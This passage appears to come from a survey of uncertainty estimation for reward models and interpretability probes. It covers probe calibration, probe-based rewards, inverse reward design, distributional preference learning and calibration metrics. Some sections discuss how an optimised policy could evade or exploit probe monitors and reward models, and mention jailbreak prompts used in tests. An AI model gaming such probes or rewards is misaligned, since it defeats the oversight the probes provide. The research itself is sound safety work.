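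Another example from the paper shows how much the probe's estimates can change when it has few labelled examples. After one labelled picture of a rabbit, the probe gave a second rabbit a 96% chance of belonging to the same concept. Adding a dog as a negative example reduced this to 60%, and adding another rabbit as a negative example reduced it to 37%.

If a model has high epistemic uncertainty about whether a sarcastic reply is honest, developers should label more sarcastic replies. High aleatoric uncertainty about whether a tactful omission is honest probably means that people disagree about whether such omissions are dishonest.

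Wang and colleagues tested the method on synthetic and real images and reported that it measured both kinds of uncertainty accurately and detected unfamiliar images as well as established methods did. Its similarity measure could cause problems under optimisation, however, because it depends on the angle between activations and hardly at all on their length. If a familiar reply has activations of length 10 and a policy learns to produce replies with activations of length 100 in the same direction, the cosine is 0.996. The probe then treats the new replies as almost identical to the familiar one, although none of its examples are near them. With the Bayesian last layer, the uncertainty does increase in proportion to the distance.

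### Where a direction stops working

A probe can be precise but valid only in a narrow domain. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eleven language models, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, to detect whether an answer is correct. They measured the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, which is 0.5 at chance. On held-out questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.97. When tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, probes scored between 0.39 and 0.66.

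Within one dataset, 25 labelled examples were enough to find the direction in a small model with 90% of the accuracy achieved using the full data. An error bar from resampling that dataset's questions would soon have narrowed, but it wouldn't have predicted the failure on other datasets. Training on several datasets together raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. This seems to widen the range of questions the probe covers, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe will work on a kind of question missing from all the datasets.

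Cho and colleagues found that a very simple rule matched a trained probe. They averaged the activations for correct answers and for incorrect answers, and compared a new answer's distance from each average:

confidence = exp(−d_c) / (exp(−d_c) + exp(−d_i))

Here d_c is the distance from the correct average and d_i the distance from the incorrect one. An answer at distances 1 and 3 gets a confidence of 0.88, and so does an answer at distances 101 and 103, which resembles neither group. The formula uses only the difference between the distances, as a linear probe does in effect, so its confidence can't be used to detect inputs outside the domain of validity. A large value for the smaller distance would be a crude but useful warning.

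Developers can estimate the domain by holding out whole kinds of input, as in the test proposed for embeddings. For an honesty probe, these could be medical questions, personal advice and fiction, and the lowest score among them would best indicate how the probe would perform on unfamiliar replies. But these inputs would all be ordinary, unlike many that a policy optimized for high readings might produce.

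### Probe readings as a training reward

Such a policy is a harder test. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probe readings to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open language model from Google, to make fewer false statements. All seven authors work at Goodfire, an interpretability company that would benefit commercially if such methods succeed.

The researchers began with about 20,000 prompts that call for long, factual answers. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracted the checkable claims from Gemma's answers, searched the web, and labelled each claim as supported or hallucinated. The researchers used these labels to train one probe to find claims in a text and a second to estimate the probability that a claim is false. When this estimate was above 0.7, the system prompted Gemma to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two further probes estimated the probability that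 a retraction or correction had dealt with the error. This probability was the main part of the reward, and the researchers multiplied it by Gemma's own ratings for legibility and relevance.

The full system, in which the probes monitor the output and choose the best of 32 attempts at each correction, reduced the number of hallucinations by 58%. Prasad and colleagues attribute 10 percentage points of this to the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, 13 to the corrections themselves, and 35 to inserting corrections into the text as the model writes, which makes later errors less likely. The untrained model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced hallucinations by about 31%, so training and the choice among 32 attempts account for a little under half of the total reduction.

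The method depends on the probes being calibrated. Prasad and colleagues plotted predicted probabilities against observed frequencies on held-out data and described the match as close, although in their discussion they call the probes only "decently well-calibrated". When the full system ran, 85% of the claims it flagged were hallucinations, and it caught 56% of all hallucinations. The 85% is consistent with good calibration above the threshold of 0.7, but it doesn't test calibration at lower probabilities.

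Even a calibrated reading has no error bar. A reading of 0.6 would produce the same reward whether it was based on as much evidence as the fruit estimate or as little as the blicket estimate. Steiner warned that when one number represents both the output and its uncertainty, a search for high outputs should be especially good at finding unintended ones.

The main safeguard was to compute the reward from probes on a frozen copy of the original model. If the probes had read the activations of the model being trained, that model could have learned to represent false claims differently while still making them. With a frozen copy, it could get a higher reading only by writing different text. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own summary of the work, presents this as the reason the model didn't learn to evade the probes.

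Readings from a frozen copy can still be wrong. Like a reward model, a frozen model with a probe takes in text and returns a score, so a policy can still find text that the probe scores too highly. Prasad and colleagues show one failed correction that received a reading of 0.785. The legibility and relevance ratings presumably ruled out some of the strangest text.

The results do give some evidence about the probes' domain of validity. During 360 steps of training, the share of hallucinations that the model fixed or retracted rose, according to Gemini, and the share it fixed was still rising at the end. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, quality peaked and then declined, but that had not happened here by the end of training. The reward probes also worked about as well on the model's activations after training as before. This comparison used one training run. It measured the success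 rate of the best of 32 attempts, so it mainly tests whether the probes still ranked attempts usefully. If training had halved every reading, the ranking would have stayed the same, but the probes would have lost their calibration.

However, the optimisation was fairly mild. Prasad and colleagues chose the best of at most 256 attempts, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 4.5 nats, compared with about 10 for the largest samples in Gao and colleagues' work. Prasad and colleagues also found that repeated or severe corrections occasionally pushed the model's writing far from normal text and made it degenerate. Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point".

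Gemini provided both the training labels and the evaluation, so any mistake it makes consistently would count as a success. Prasad and colleagues partly addressed this by checking labels by hand. They hope to apply the method next to flattery, where a web search couldn't supply the labels.

### Concepts or likely answers

In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (September 2026) challenge the assumption that these probes detect concepts. They argue that a probe for correctness or safety mostly picks up how likely the model is to give an answer. They add up the probabilities of all the ways a model could express an answer and call the total the answer's mass. If a model writes "56" with probability 0.4 and "fifty-six" with probability 0.2, the mass is 0.6.

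Correct answers usually have more mass than wrong ones, so a probe that detected only mass would seem to detect correctness. To separate the two, Yu and colleagues trained one set of probes on pairs in which the correct answer had much more mass than the wrong one, and another set on pairs in which it had much less. Both sets were trained with accurate labels. On the same test questions, the first set chose the correct answer more often than a baseline that picks the answer with the highest average log-probability, while the second set chose it less often than the baseline. This held for all twelve combinations of four models and three datasets, which covered science questions, social bias and safety.

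They also trained probes entirely on pairs of wrong answers, with the more likely one as the target. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the base version of the model Goodfire trained, such a probe answered 83% of science questions correctly, compared with 65% for the baseline.

The second set of probes provides the strongest evidence. Its labels fitted two rules equally well, "choose the correct answer" and "choose the less likely answer". If the activations had contained a strong signal for correctness that was independent of mass, the probes could have learned the first rule and done well on the test. Their poor results suggest that the signal for mass was much stronger. A signal for correctness may still be present, since a probe with access to both will rely mainly on the stronger one.

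A model gives a high probability to claims that people often repeat, and some of these are false, so a probe that tracks probability mass instead of honesty would rate a popular misconception as honest. This would be a serious error when measuring human values. Because all the models would share this error, the error bars could stay narrow.

Some earlier results from Cho and colleagues bear on the objection. On TruthfulQA, where the popular answer is often wrong, their probes did far better than two measures based on the model's output: the probability the model gives when asked whether an answer is true, and how much its answers vary in meaning when it answers repeatedly. On ordinary questions, the probes did no better than these measures. The advantage on misconceptions suggests that the activations contain information that the output doesn't. But the probes had trained on other TruthfulQA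 questions, so they could have learned to prefer the less likely answer. A probe with that rule would fail on ordinary questions, and some of the transfer scores were below chance. Neither output measure is the same as mass, either, so the results don't settle the objection.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their experiments used fixed lists of possible answers, because mass is hard to estimate for open-ended text. Goodfire used its probes to judge claims and corrections within long answers, so those probes may not rely on mass to the same extent.

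A direction can be useful even if it doesn't represent the concept it is named after. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) found directions that separate ambiguous sentences from clear ones and used them to guide fine-tuning. They did not claim that the directions were the models' true representation of ambiguity. The models' confidence became better calibrated, which the researchers could check by comparing confidence with accuracy. A developer who uses an honesty probe as a reward has less assurance, because training will favour whatever the probe detects, including in cases that nobody checks.

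Developers can test for this problem before they use a probe. Suppose the correct answer is the more likely one in 80% of the test pairs. A probe that detects only mass will be right on those pairs and wrong on the other 20%, so developers should report accuracy on that 20% separately. They can also train the probe on an equal number of pairs of each kind, so that mass no longer predicts the label. Any accuracy above 50% on a similarly balanced test set must then come from something else.

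## Representing uncertainty about what people's feedback means

Accurate labels can fit two different rules, as the probe labels fitted both "choose the correct answer" and "choose the less likely answer". Human feedback is often ambiguous in the same way. If training is a form of communication, as Steiner suggests, a natural approach is to list several things people might mean by their feedback, give each a probability, and update the probabilities as more feedback arrives.

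### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning takes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, the reverse of reinforcement learning, which searches for behaviour that earns a given reward. Early methods returned a single reward, but *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) showed how to infer a probability distribution over rewards.

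Their method begins with a prior, P(R), which is the probability of each possible reward R before anyone has observed any behaviour. It then assumes that a person in situation s takes action a with probability:

P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q(s, a, R)) / (the sum of exp(α Q) over all available actions)

Q is the total future reward, according to R, if she takes action a and makes the best possible choices afterwards. The constant α measures how reliably she chooses well. If α is 0 she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost never makes a mistake. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

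P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

For a single choice between two replies, with α = 1, the probability of each action is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. The method can therefore treat a labeller's comparison as one kind of behaviour to learn from.

Suppose a labeller might want honest replies, replies that seem honest to her, or praise, and each reading starts with a probability of one third. Under either honesty reading, the candid reply A is worth 1.2 and the flattering reply B is worth 0.4. If she wants praise, these values are swapped. After she chooses A once, the probabilities are 41%, 41% and 18%. After five such choices, they are 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%. Another 10,000 would all but rule out praise, but the two honesty readings would remain equally likely because they predict the same choices.

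Suppose reply C contains a convincing falsehood. It is worth −1 if she wants honest replies and 1.2 if she wants replies that seem honest to her. Its expected value is about 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. An ensemble whose members have all learned to reward replies that seem honest would give C a high score and a narrow error bar.

The wide error bar may still have no effect on what a system does. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the highest expected reward is the one that would be best if the posterior mean were the true reward. For a fixed policy, total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards in each situation, so averaging the totals over the posterior gives the same result as averaging the rewards first and then adding them up with the same weights. A system that maximises expected reward therefore treats C like a reply known to be worth 0.1. The spread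 matters if the system can gather more information, if a person can overrule it, as in the off-switch game, or if its decision rule penalises risk.

Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on randomly generated problems with between 10 and 1,000 situations, using simulated agents that behaved well but not perfectly. The inferred rewards were closer to the truth than those from an earlier method, and the resulting policies also lost less reward. But these agents were trying to maximise a reward, as the model assumes. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it has to work out the best behaviour for each candidate reward. The researchers reduced the computation by moving through the candidates in small steps, so that the best behaviour for one was usually a good starting point for the next.

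### A stated reward as evidence

Writing a reward function is also a kind of behaviour, and it too can mislead anyone who takes it literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target. She expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and dirt. She doesn't think of lava, so the reward doesn't mention it, but the robot then encounters some.

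Inverse reward design treats the reward that Alice wrote as evidence about the reward she wanted. It assumes that:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β V)

V is the average true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the settings Alice had in mind, and β measures her skill at writing rewards. The exact probabilities are difficult to calculate because they have to add up to 1 over every reward she could have written. One approximation Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used was to find the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training and run inverse reinforcement learning as though Alice had demonstrated it β times.

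If the robot's route in training crosses ten squares of dirt, two of grass and none of lava, its true value is:

V = 10 × (value of dirt) + 2 × (value of grass) + 0 × (value of lava)

The value of lava is multiplied by zero for every route in training, so Alice's stated reward is equally likely whatever lava is worth. If the prior treats the terrains as independent, the posterior for lava's value is the same as the prior.

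Suppose lava may be worth −10, 0 or +1, each with probability one third, and a detour around it reduces the reward by 2. A robot that takes the stated reward literally values lava at 0 and crosses it. The posterior mean is (−10 + 0 + 1) / 3 = −3, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the detour. Compared with crossing, the detour loses 2 if lava is harmless and 3 if it is good, but gains 8 if it is dangerous, for an average gain of 1.

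The gain depends on the numbers in the prior, since Alice's reward gives no evidence about lava. If the three values were −4, 0 and +4, the mean would be 0 and the robot would cross, just as it would if it took the stated reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sampled possible rewards from the posterior and chose the route with the best worst-case result across the sample, rather than the highest expected reward. Under this rule, the robot would take the detour with either set of values. They acknowledge that the rule also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. If an unknown terrain might be worth −3, 0 or +100, the robot would give up 2 units of reward to avoid it.

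Worst-case planning also needs a common zero point, for the same reason that reward ensembles need centring. Suppose action 1 is worth 4 under one possible reward and −1 under another, while action 2 is worth 0 under both. The worst values are −1 and 0, so worst-case planning picks action 2. If we add 5 to both actions' values under the second reward, which leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, the worst values become 4 and 0, and worst-case planning picks action 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results by setting the value of average behaviour in training to zero.

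The approach can also help when two features always occur together in training. In another of their tests, two sensors both identified the terrain correctly during training, but in the new setting one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A reward based on either sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, so both were equally likely to be what Alice meant, and the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. The same approach could apply to a rule that rewards citations in legal answers. If answers with more citations were also more accurate in the cases the rule's author had in mind, she may have wanted accuracy.

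In the simplest simulations, inverse reward design made the robot much less likely to enter lava than literal planning did. It also helped when the robot had only raw observations with no label for lava. It performed worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target before the inference began. Estimating uncertainty afterward couldn't recover the lost distinction between lava and target, and the same is true of distinctions lost in scores and embeddings.

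New environments can provide the missing evidence. The method in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) proposes new environments to the designer and treats each reward she states as reliable only in the environments she has already considered. If Alice sees a map with lava, she can revise her reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes a related method in which the true reward need not be among the rewards the designer can choose, so the system doesn't have to assume that she could have written down exactly what she wanted.

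### Why more behaviour may not settle the question

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that even if we know exactly what someone does and assume that it is optimal, many different rewards can explain it, including a reward of zero for everything, which makes all behaviour equally good. They suggested choosing a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they also favoured small rewards that are zero in most situations. These rules select a single reward by adding preferences about what it should look like, and no observation supports one rule over another.

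Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward, or adding 100 to each, doesn't change which behaviour is best. Other ambiguity would disappear if we could watch the person in enough different settings, as when Alice sees the lava. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) identifies a further kind that can remain even after we have seen what a person would do in every situation.

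They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward and a planner, which is the process that turns the reward into behaviour and includes all her biases. We observe only the behaviour. Suppose a labeller always chooses the candid reply. These pairs all predict the same choices:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Candour | She picks what she wants most |
| Flattery | She picks what she wants least |
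| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed habit |

For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. The formula from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem when each choice stands alone, as when a labeller compares two replies. Changing the sign of both α and the reward then leaves the probability of every choice unchanged, so we can't tell from her choices whether she is good at getting what she wants or equally good at getting the opposite. Researchers avoid this problem only by assuming that α is positive.

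Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's choices does not rule out the seemingly far-fetched one that she always picks what she wants least. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of each pair of preferences and decision method by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program needs only two extra minus signs to turn a sensible pair into its opposite, so the two are about equally simple. The pair with the fixed habit may be simpler than either, because it contains little more than a copy of the behaviour.

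A realistic account also has to specify the strength of each bias. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reward and planner that explained this would need extra detail that the behaviour alone doesn't determine. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong explanations. This last step is a conjecture supported by informal arguments, and the results about simplicity also assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

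People nonetheless infer each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. For instance, suppose a labeller prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. She may want confidence, or she may want accuracy and have been fooled. Developers could show her the facts and see whether she changes her choice, but this is informative only if they assume that someone who changes her choice after learning the facts was mistaken the first time. Asking her what she wants has the same limitation, because her answer is also behaviour, which becomes evidence about her values once we assume that people usually know and say what they want.

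### Keeping several readings of the same labels

Bayesian methods need someone to supply the list of possible rewards. Armstrong has also worked on what he calls concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept from familiar examples to new situations where features that used to occur together no longer do. A system that does this has to detect that several concepts fit the old examples, and then determine which one people meant.

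*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduced a way to generate the competing concepts automatically. It trains several heads on one set of labelled examples and also uses a second set, without labels, from the situations where the system will work. The training loss is:

loss = error on the labelled examples + λ₁ × (mutual information between the heads on the unlabelled examples) + λ₂ × (a regularisation term)

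Mutual information measures how well one head's prediction can be guessed from another's. Suppose two heads each choose the first reply in half of the unlabelled pairs. If they always agree, the mutual information is 0.69 nats. If they agree half the time, as unrelated predictions would, it is 0. If they always disagree, it is again 0.69, because each head's choice can still be worked out from the other's. Keeping mutual information low during training therefore encourages the heads to rely on different features while fitting the same labels.

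In the labelled pairs about the novel, the honest reply is also the one that seems honest. If the unlabelled pairs include some convincing falsehoods, one head might learn to prefer honest replies and another to prefer replies that seem honest. The method then finds the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, obtains labels for a few of them, and keeps the head that predicts those labels best. An ordinary ensemble has no such term in its loss, so its members may all learn whichever feature is easiest.

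For this example to work, the embedding must contain some information about whether a claim is true, and the unlabelled pairs must include cases where truth and appearance differ. The final labels must also come from someone who can tell true claims from convincing false ones. If the original labeller judges the disputed pairs, she will prefer the convincing falsehoods, and the method will discard the head that tracks truth. With a fact-checker's labels, the method would keep that head.

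### When the readings come from different people

Sometimes several readings of the feedback are correct because different people gave it for different reasons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity, mood or instructions.

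One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility if the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 20. Mentioning it is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 on average. But only 20% of comparisons favour mentioning it, so an ordinary reward model learns a difference of log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, between the reward for mentioning the grant and the reward for omitting it, and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

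Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, an ordinary reward model ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that people prefer it to the other options. This ranking can differ sharply from the ranking by average value. In their simulation, each option is a number a between 0 and 1. Everyone values options below 0.8 at a, while half the people value options above 0.8 at 2a and the other half value them at 0. The average value is always a. The people who value option 0.9 highly prefer it to a random alternative 90% of the time, and the rest prefer it 10% of the time, with ties counting as half. For option 0.4, the same two groups' figures are 40% and 60%. Both options average 50%, so an ordinary reward model gives them the same score, although the average value of option 0.9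 is more than twice that of option 0.4.

Distributional preference learning predicts a distribution of values for each reply. One version predicts a mean and a variance, like the mean-variance heads described earlier. The other predicts a probability for each of a fixed set of possible values. Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that the spread in both versions comes from hidden context, not limited data, so it can remain even with unlimited comparisons.

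They tested both versions on a public dataset in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. The reward models didn't know which instruction applied to a comparison. To see how much hidden context mattered, the researchers calculated:

r² = variance of the mean values / (variance of the mean values + average variance within replies)

A lower r² means that hidden context explains more of the variation. With the mean-variance version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. With the other version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the conflict between the instructions, but an r² of 0.53 came from the combined data in the mean-variance version and from the harmlessness data alone in the other. r² is therefore much more useful for comparing datasets under one version than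 as an absolute measure.

The researchers also used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful reply from a chatbot. For each prompt they compared a safe reply with a harmful one and recorded how often the reward model scored the harmful reply higher. A cautious variant scored each reply by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean:

| Reward model | Training data | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
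|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributions helped only when replies were ranked by the cautious score, the 1st percentile of each reply's distribution. This nearly halved the ordinary model's failure rate in the better case and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. The cautious score works because a reply that is helpful but harmful has a wide distribution. For example, a reply like this with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 has a 1st percentile of about −1.3, while a refusal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a 1st percentile of about 0.03, so the refusal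 ranks higher. The test used ready-made replies, so it doesn't show what would happen if a policy were optimized to produce replies with a high 1st percentile.

Caution has a less predictable effect on the Pell Grant, because the result depends on which option counts as 0. If leaving the grant out counts as 0 for everyone, mentioning it has a worst value of −1, so leaving it out gets the higher cautious score. If, for low-income students, leaving it out counts as −20 and mentioning it counts as 0, then mentioning it gets the higher cautious score. The preferences are the same in both cases, and comparisons can't show which zero point is right or how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are.

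Both versions also compare independent draws from the two replies' distributions, although the same person judges both replies. Suppose half of people value a blunt reply at 1 and half at −1, and everyone values a misspelled copy 0.1 lower. Everyone prefers the original, but it would score higher in only 75% of independent draws. To fit this unanimous preference, training has to shrink the spread or exaggerate the gap between the means, so the model may understate how much people disagree about blunt replies.

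Numerical ratings avoid some of these problems. If the ratings are accurate and everyone uses the scale the same way, an ordinary regression recovers the average value. The quantile heads that Pan and colleagues trained in 2026 similarly estimate the spread of ratings. Neither the average nor the spread determines whether a large benefit to a few students should outweigh a small annoyance to many others.

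### Demski's objections

Some writers, including Armstrong, have argued that a system could avoid Goodhart's law by keeping a probability distribution over what people want. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, disputed this in a blog post, *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019).

His main technical objection is that Bayesian methods usually need to assume that one of the hypotheses is true, which is called realizability. Without this assumption, more data may never lead to a sensible answer. For example, suppose a coin is fair, but a system considers only a 30% and a 70% chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. After 100 tosses, the difference between heads and tails is typically about 10, which gives odds of roughly 4,800 to 1 in favour of one of the two wrong answers. Later tosses may switch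 the system to the other wrong answer, but it is nearly always confident in one of them.

With human values, the true reward may be missing from the list because nobody thought of it, or because no single reward function matches what people want. Suppose crossing lava is really worth −100, but the list contains only −10, 0 and +1. A robot that averages these values expects −3 from crossing, so it will cross rather than take a detour worth −4. Demski thinks a broader list helps but doesn't guarantee safety, because the world is far more complicated than any distribution a system can store.

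Demski also argues that an average of several imperfect rewards is itself an imperfect reward. If optimising one proxy very hard is dangerous, it isn't clear why averaging several should remove the danger. Suppose the true reward has a weight of 0.4, the other readings share the remaining 0.6, and each reading scores plans from 0 to 1. A plan that scores 0 on the true reward and 1 on all the others has an average of 0.60. A plan that scores 1 on the true reward and 0.3 on the others has an average of 0.58, so the system chooses the first plan, which is worthless according to the true reward. Demski notes that, without further assumptions, only a weight above one half would guarantee the true reward any consideration.

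The different interpretations of people's feedback give ordinary plans similar scores because they all fit the same feedback, but their scores for strange plans can differ widely. A more thorough search for the plan with the highest average score is therefore more likely to find a strange plan that scores extremely high under most interpretations but terribly under one.

This second objection depends on the weights. If the reward that appears to be the true one really has a 40% chance of being so, giving it up for a larger gain elsewhere is the right decision on average. Demski accepts that maximising expected value is best when the probabilities are objectively correct. The choice is a mistake if the 40% should have been 90%. Developers have little evidence to check these weights, particularly for readings that predict the same feedback.

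A record of how past plans turned out can correct errors that Bayesian updating misses. If plans with estimates above 0.99 have turned out to be worth 0.5 on average, a system can lower all such estimates, and the plan it ranks highest might then be one with an estimate of 0.989. Demski considers this kind of calibration a better answer to the optimizer's curse than Bayesian updating alone. But there may be no record of outcomes for the most extreme plans.

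### The replies

One reply to the post, apparently from Armstrong, agreed that realizability is necessary but proposed to achieve it by definition. If researchers define what people want as the output of a specified procedure, the set of hypotheses contains the correct answer as long as it covers everything the procedure could produce. The difficulty then lies in choosing the procedure, which depends on normative assumptions that could be wrong.

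According to the same reply, the threshold of one half is too pessimistic if human values are fragile, so that losing one important ingredient causes a very large loss. A true reward with a weight of only 0.1 can block a plan that would reduce it by 10, because the expected loss of 1 exceeds the 0.9 that the other readings could contribute if each gained 1. The lava example works this way, since one reading with a large loss outweighs two under which crossing does no harm. This protection depends on the hypotheses including the size of the loss. Demski agreed that an extra assumption was necessary, but preferred to look for one based on how the readings were learned, since readings that fit the same data should overlap.

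Another commenter argued that the list needn't include the correct reading, as long as at least one reading on it ruled out each plan that people's real preferences would rule out. Disagreement between the readings would then make it worthwhile to ask a person before acting. Demski replied that asking has downsides, so a system that maximises expected value will eventually stop. The remaining readings may be ones that no available evidence can distinguish, and the system will then optimise their average.

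Demski mentioned multiplying the scores after raising each to the power of its weight, a rule that never gives up a reading completely. In the example above, the worthless plan gets 0^0.4 × 1^0.6 = 0, while the other gets 1^0.4 × 0.3^0.6, or about 0.49, and wins. He expected the rule to have problems of its own, and it has at least two. A mistaken reading with a weight of 1% can block any plan by scoring it at 0, and the result depends on where each reading places its zero.

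The commenter who proposed the vetoes also suggested a way to find missing hypotheses. Before carrying out an unusual plan, the system would try to construct a new reading that fits all or most of the feedback so far but under which the plan would be a disaster. If it succeeds, it has a specific question to ask. *Diversify and Disambiguate* automates part of this idea by searching for rules that fit the old labels but differ on new examples. Both searches can find only readings that the model can represent.

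## Testing whether an uncertainty estimate can be trusted

An error bar predicts how wrong a score is likely to be, so developers can test it like any other prediction. It makes sense to start with ordinary comparisons, which take little effort to test, and finish with the replies that a policy produces under heavy optimisation, where errors do the most damage. If an estimate fails an early test, the later ones probably aren't worth running. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, because error bars can be accurate for ordinary replies and far too narrow for strange ones.

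### Calibration on held-out comparisons

Developers begin with comparisons that they kept out of training and check whether the reward model's probabilities match people's choices. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the predictions into groups, or bins, by their stated probability, and compares each bin's average with the share of predictions that came true:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |observed share − average stated probability|

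Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, and n is the total. Suppose 600 predictions have an average confidence of 0.6 and come true 58% of the time, while another 400 have an average confidence of 0.9 and come true 80% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10, or about 0.05. Most of the error comes from the second bin, where the model is overconfident.

If a preference dataset always lists the preferred reply first, the first reply wins 100% of the time in every bin, whatever the model predicts. *RewardUQ* therefore enters each comparison twice, once in each order.

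A low ECE doesn't show that a model has learned anything. A model that gives every comparison a probability of 0.5 has an ECE of exactly zero on the doubled data. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. This model gets 0.25, while one that predicts 0.9 and is right nine times in ten gets 0.09. Hahami and colleagues recommend the Brier score for training too. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested reward models on picking the best of four replies and found that the best-calibrated ones also tended to be accurate, though a model could do well on one measure and not the other.

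On familiar data, poor calibration is easy to repair. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on people's everyday conversations with chatbots, used half of a benchmark to fit two constants, a and b:

confidence = sigmoid(a × score gap + b)

On the other half, the ECE was only 2.76%. But as long as a is positive, this step doesn't change the comparisons' ranking by score gap, so it can't help separate the model's errors from its correct predictions. The constants may also be wrong for a different kind of comparison.

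Small test sets can also mislead, because the ECE adds up absolute gaps and chance alone makes it positive. With 100 comparisons in a bin and a true probability near 0.5, the observed share will typically be off by about 0.04 even if the model is perfectly calibrated. The difference between an ECE of 0.05 and 0.06 on a thousand comparisons therefore means very little.

The ECE tests the stated probabilities but not the error bars around them. *RewardUQ* introduces the expected bound calibration error to test the error bars. It groups comparisons by the lower end of the range for the preference probability and counts only the amount by which this lower end exceeds the observed share. If the lower ends in a bin average 0.70 and people choose the reply 66% of the time, the bin's error is 0.04. If they choose it 75% of the time, the error is zero. This detects error bars that are too narrow,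 but a range from 0 to 1 for every comparison would also have an error of zero. The measure checks only averages, since a single choice can't show whether the range for that pair was right.

### Whether high uncertainty marks the errors

A useful error bar is wider where the model is wrong. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the intervals around the two scores don't overlap. In the example of the friend's novel, the scores of 1.2 and 0.4 with margins of 0.5 give overlapping intervals, so the prediction is unconfident, but it would be confident with margins of 0.3.

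Suppose a team tests a reward model on 1,000 pairs with these results:

| Prediction | Confident | Unconfident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| Wrong | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The model is right 94% of the time when it is confident and 74% of the time when it isn't, so the error bars help predict whether it is right. If they didn't, it would be right 80% of the time in both groups.

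RewardUQ combines these counts into a ranking score:

ranking score = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT)

T and F are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident ones among them. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much overall accuracy matters, and RewardUQ uses 0.2. In the example, the score is:

300 / (800 + 40) − 20 / (200 + 160) = 300/840 − 20/360 = 0.30

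If the team had picked the 320 confident predictions at random, about 256 would have been right and 64 wrong, and the score would have been 0.13.

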